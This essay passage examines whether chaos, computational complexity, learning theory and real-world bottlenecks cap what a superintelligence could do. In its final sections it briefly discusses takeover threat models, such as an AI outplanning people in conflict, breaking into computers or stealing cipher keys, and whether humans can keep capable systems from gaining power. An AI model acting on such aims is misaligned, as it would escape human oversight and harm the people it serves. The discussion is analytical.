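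Persuasion is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that experiments usually measure only whether people believe a claim or will donate a £20 bonus to charity. Neither measure shows whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. For the same reason, the experiments can't show that people are already near the limit of persuasion.

### What chaos rules out

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. If δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful, and errors grow by a factor of *e* every 1/λ days, then the forecast stays useful for about

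T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ) days.

If errors double every day, measuring to one part in a thousand gives ten days of useful forecasts, and measuring to one part in a million gives twenty. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the precision. More computation doesn't help once the simulation is more accurate than the measurements, so this limit is informational. One can prove it for any given set of equations.

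Weather is the rare case where researchers have also located the limit relative to current performance. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics are useful for about ten days, and that measurements ten times as accurate would add up to five more. A superintelligence with today's instruments could therefore not say whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon three months from now. (This limit is close to what people achieve with supercomputers. Someone looking at the sky does much worse.)

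Some processes seem unpredictable largely because people lack the measurements and computation to predict them. Gamblers see roulette as pure chance, but in 1961 Claude Shannon and the mathematician Edward Thorp tested a wearable computer that used timings of the ball and wheel to predict roughly where the ball would land. They estimated an average profit of 44% on each bet. Other people at the table could see the same ball but couldn't do the calculation before it dropped. For elections and wars, nobody has equations from which to calculate how fast errors grow, so the argument from chaos applies only by analogy.

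Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. If a small push makes a large difference later, an agent that keeps watching the system can use such pushes to steer it. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a saying attributed to John von Neumann that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A pilot can't predict the gusts an hour ahead, but can land the plane by correcting for each one as it comes. This works only where the agent can observe and act quickly enough, which people can't do with the weather.

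### Do hard problems cap every mind?

Other arguments start from computational complexity. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing a mind probably grows faster than the mind's intelligence. Suppose that building a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of effort, and that a designer supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence. If a team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, the AI supplies 2 units of effort in one period. That is enough to build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is only about 70% of the AI's own. The next mind would be weaker still, so there would be no runaway growth.

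The result depends on the assumption that each AI starts from nothing and stops after one period. If each one instead builds on the work already done, an AI of intelligence *I* supplies *I* units of effort per period, and an extra unit of intelligence takes about 2*I*. With the same quadratic difficulty and no new hardware, intelligence then grows without limit, but at a steady half a unit per period rather than explosively. Even if the difficulty grew exponentially, intelligence would still rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

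*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computation grows about tenfold a year, because each year chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms need a third as much computation for the same result. At that rate, effective computation would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. That would be enough to solve instances 100,000 times as large of a problem where the computation needed grows as the square of its size, but only enough for 33 more switches on a lock where each switch doubles the computation needed.

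Gwern sets out the general argument that computational complexity limits AI to small effects. The conclusion follows if every premise is true, but Gwern considers each of the main ones questionable or false. The first premises are that most tasks that matter are in hard complexity classes and that agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent would then solve only slightly larger ones than the rest, and so get only slightly greater rewards. The remaining premises are that these greater rewards would have only small long-term effects and that all AIs together would have a small effect too.

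The first premise is mistaken because a solution can be useful without being exact or working in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Naam gave protein folding as an example of an intractable problem, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict the folded shapes of most proteins well without simulating the folding. An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. For example, warehouse robots see less well than people, so their owners put barcodes on the floor to help them navigate.

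Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, so classes such as NP don't distinguish between two agents that face the same exponential growth, even if one has a million times as much computing power. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, he argues, robots would only need better imperfect methods than people have, even if they couldn't solve every NP problem quickly.

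Even where an AI could solve only slightly larger problems than people can, the effects could be large, because small advantages can add up over repeated contests. A player who wins 55% of games against another wins a match of 101 games about 84% of the time and a match of 1,001 games about 99.9% of the time. How often real competition resembles a long match is an empirical question.

Nearly all the limits behind these arguments depend on unproven assumptions, and even a widely trusted assumption can fail, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did. But its refutation brought no practical speedups, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would find shortcuts everywhere. If a problem really has no shortcut, as cryptographers hope is true of breaking good ciphers, a superintelligence couldn't find one either, and it would have to steal the key to read an encrypted message.

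### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that computational limits keep AI trained on data below human level. They imagine an engineer who can collect any number of examples of situations and how people behave in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. They prove that no method can do this in polynomial time, under the standard assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. They conclude that training on data can't produce human-like minds in any practical amount of time, and that existing systems only appear to come close.

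The proof starts from a known hard problem, which is to decide whether some short program fits all the labelled examples from a source or no short program does better than guessing. A fast way to learn behaviour from examples would also solve this problem.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every source of examples, including sources built to hide a pattern, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the hard sources. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the built-in preferences that make a learning method good at some patterns and bad at others.

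The theorem concerns the worst case, which often differs from the typical one, and here we have direct evidence about the typical case. The theorem's standard for success is doing slightly better than chance, and language models do far better than that on a huge variety of human text. They couldn't if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the sources in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that no test covers the full range of human situations, but then it takes experiments to find out how the theorem bears on real systems. And since people exist, no theorem about learning from examples could show that no physical process can produce human intelligence, or that nothing more intelligent is possible.

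### Waiting for the world

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects enormous benefits from AI but not unlimited ones. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows the economists' idea of diminishing returns and asks what else progress needs once intelligence is plentiful. The list has five items:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and machines move at their own pace
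- data, which particle physicists, for example, lack however clever they are
- the complexity of some systems, including chaotic ones
- constraints from people, such as laws, clinical trials and unwillingness to change
- physical laws

Amodei thinks AI would get around many of these limits over time, but never all of them. He estimates that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, far less than the speed-up in thinking alone.

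Suppose a drug lowers the risk of dying within five years from 10% to 8%. A clinical trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence. No analysis could make a much smaller trial as reliable, because chance alone would often produce a difference that large. But if a more intelligent designer found a drug that lowered the risk to 2%, about 130 patients per group would be enough, because the larger effect is easier to detect. Either trial would still take five years, unless someone discovered an earlier sign that the drug was working.

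Limits on computation make it hard to replace the experiment with a simulation. The equations for electrons and atomic nuclei have been known for a century, and in principle they determine the properties of almost any material. But an exact description of 28 electrons, the number in one unit of table salt, takes 10^84 numbers on a grid with only ten points in each direction, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Physicists use approximations instead. The computing time of one common method grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate method grows as the fourth power. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons they take about two years and 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method can be wrong by around 10% about a basic electrical property of a simple crystal.

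A perfect crystal's composition and the laws of physics determine its properties, so the limit on predicting them is computational. Nobody has ruled out much better approximations, and quantum computers may help with some of these calculations. For a real piece of silicon, information is missing too, because its properties depend on impurities that no one has measured. Making and testing the material avoids both problems, since the sample obeys the exact equations and contains the actual impurities. But a test runs only in real time and covers only that sample. Researchers therefore simulate thousands of candidates roughly and then make the few that look best. A superintelligence with better approximations would need to make fewer.

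Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can advance. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours because it could simulate the game. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could put them on the road and collect data. Knowledge about societies may require experiments on people, which societies will rightly restrict. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and sometimes drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so driving can't require decades of data. It attributes the slow progress to the machines' low data efficiency.

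The reply seems right about learning to drive. Teenagers have about sixteen years of experience with moving objects, as well as whatever evolution has given them, but a capable AI would also start with a great deal of knowledge. The reply is weaker on proving that the driver is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as American drivers. Fatal accidents are so rare that each mile provides very little evidence, however intelligent the driver. Near misses, simulations and software inspections could reduce the number of miles needed, if regulators accept them as evidence.

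### Do experiments or ideas limit AI research?

The same dispute matters most for AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could improve very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, because the easy discoveries come first. If the researchers are programs, a company could run 18 times as many after little more than a year of growth in effective computation. But the programs would still have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and manufacturing better chips takes physical work.

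Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, and thinking increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, progress becomes about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes less than twice as fast, because the researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

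In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity, meaning how readily thinking and computing power can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The two could readily replace each other in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which accounts for experiments having to grow with the largest models, so the evidence is compatible with very different futures. The data also come from a period when people did nearly all the thinking, and the elasticity may change when there is a hundred times as much thinking.

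Most experiments on AI models, like those in TasteVal, are computations on data that the researcher already has, so better thinking can replace some of them. TasteVal doesn't show how many. For some results, the experiment itself may be the shortest calculation, so even a perfect researcher would have to run it.

### How much room is there above people?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a superintelligence would have limits, but argue that it could still be far more capable than people. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that transistors switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing, a machine could think about 10,000 times as fast as a person. Machines can also copy themselves, have larger memories and improve their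 own design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution stopped at the human brain because it was enough to build a civilisation, not because evolution had reached a physical limit.

Physical limits allow far more computation than a human brain appears to perform. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match what a brain does. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, physics would allow about 7,000 times as much computation for the same power, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. Physics also allows faster signals, since nerve signals travel at most about 120 metres a second and light travels 2.5 million times faster.

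These figures show that computation could be faster and larger, but how much more an agent could achieve with it depends on the task. Ten thousand times the speed would change nothing in tic-tac-toe and add little to a three-month weather forecast, but it would help enormously with mathematics, programming and any other work where the answer follows from what the agent already knows. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that a superintelligence be far better at enough of the things that decide a conflict, such as planning, engineering and breaking into computers. The limits above allow for this but don't guarantee that each of those fields has that much room for improvement.

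Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people can keep capable systems from acquiring it. That disagreement is about what people will let AI systems do, and no theorem about learning or computation is relevant to it.

To a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person, a five-year clinical trial would seem to last 50,000 years. The mind could spend that time searching every earlier trial, genome and published measurement for evidence that would make the new trial unnecessary. It might find the answer within a day if those records already determine whether the drug works, but otherwise it would have to wait the full five years.
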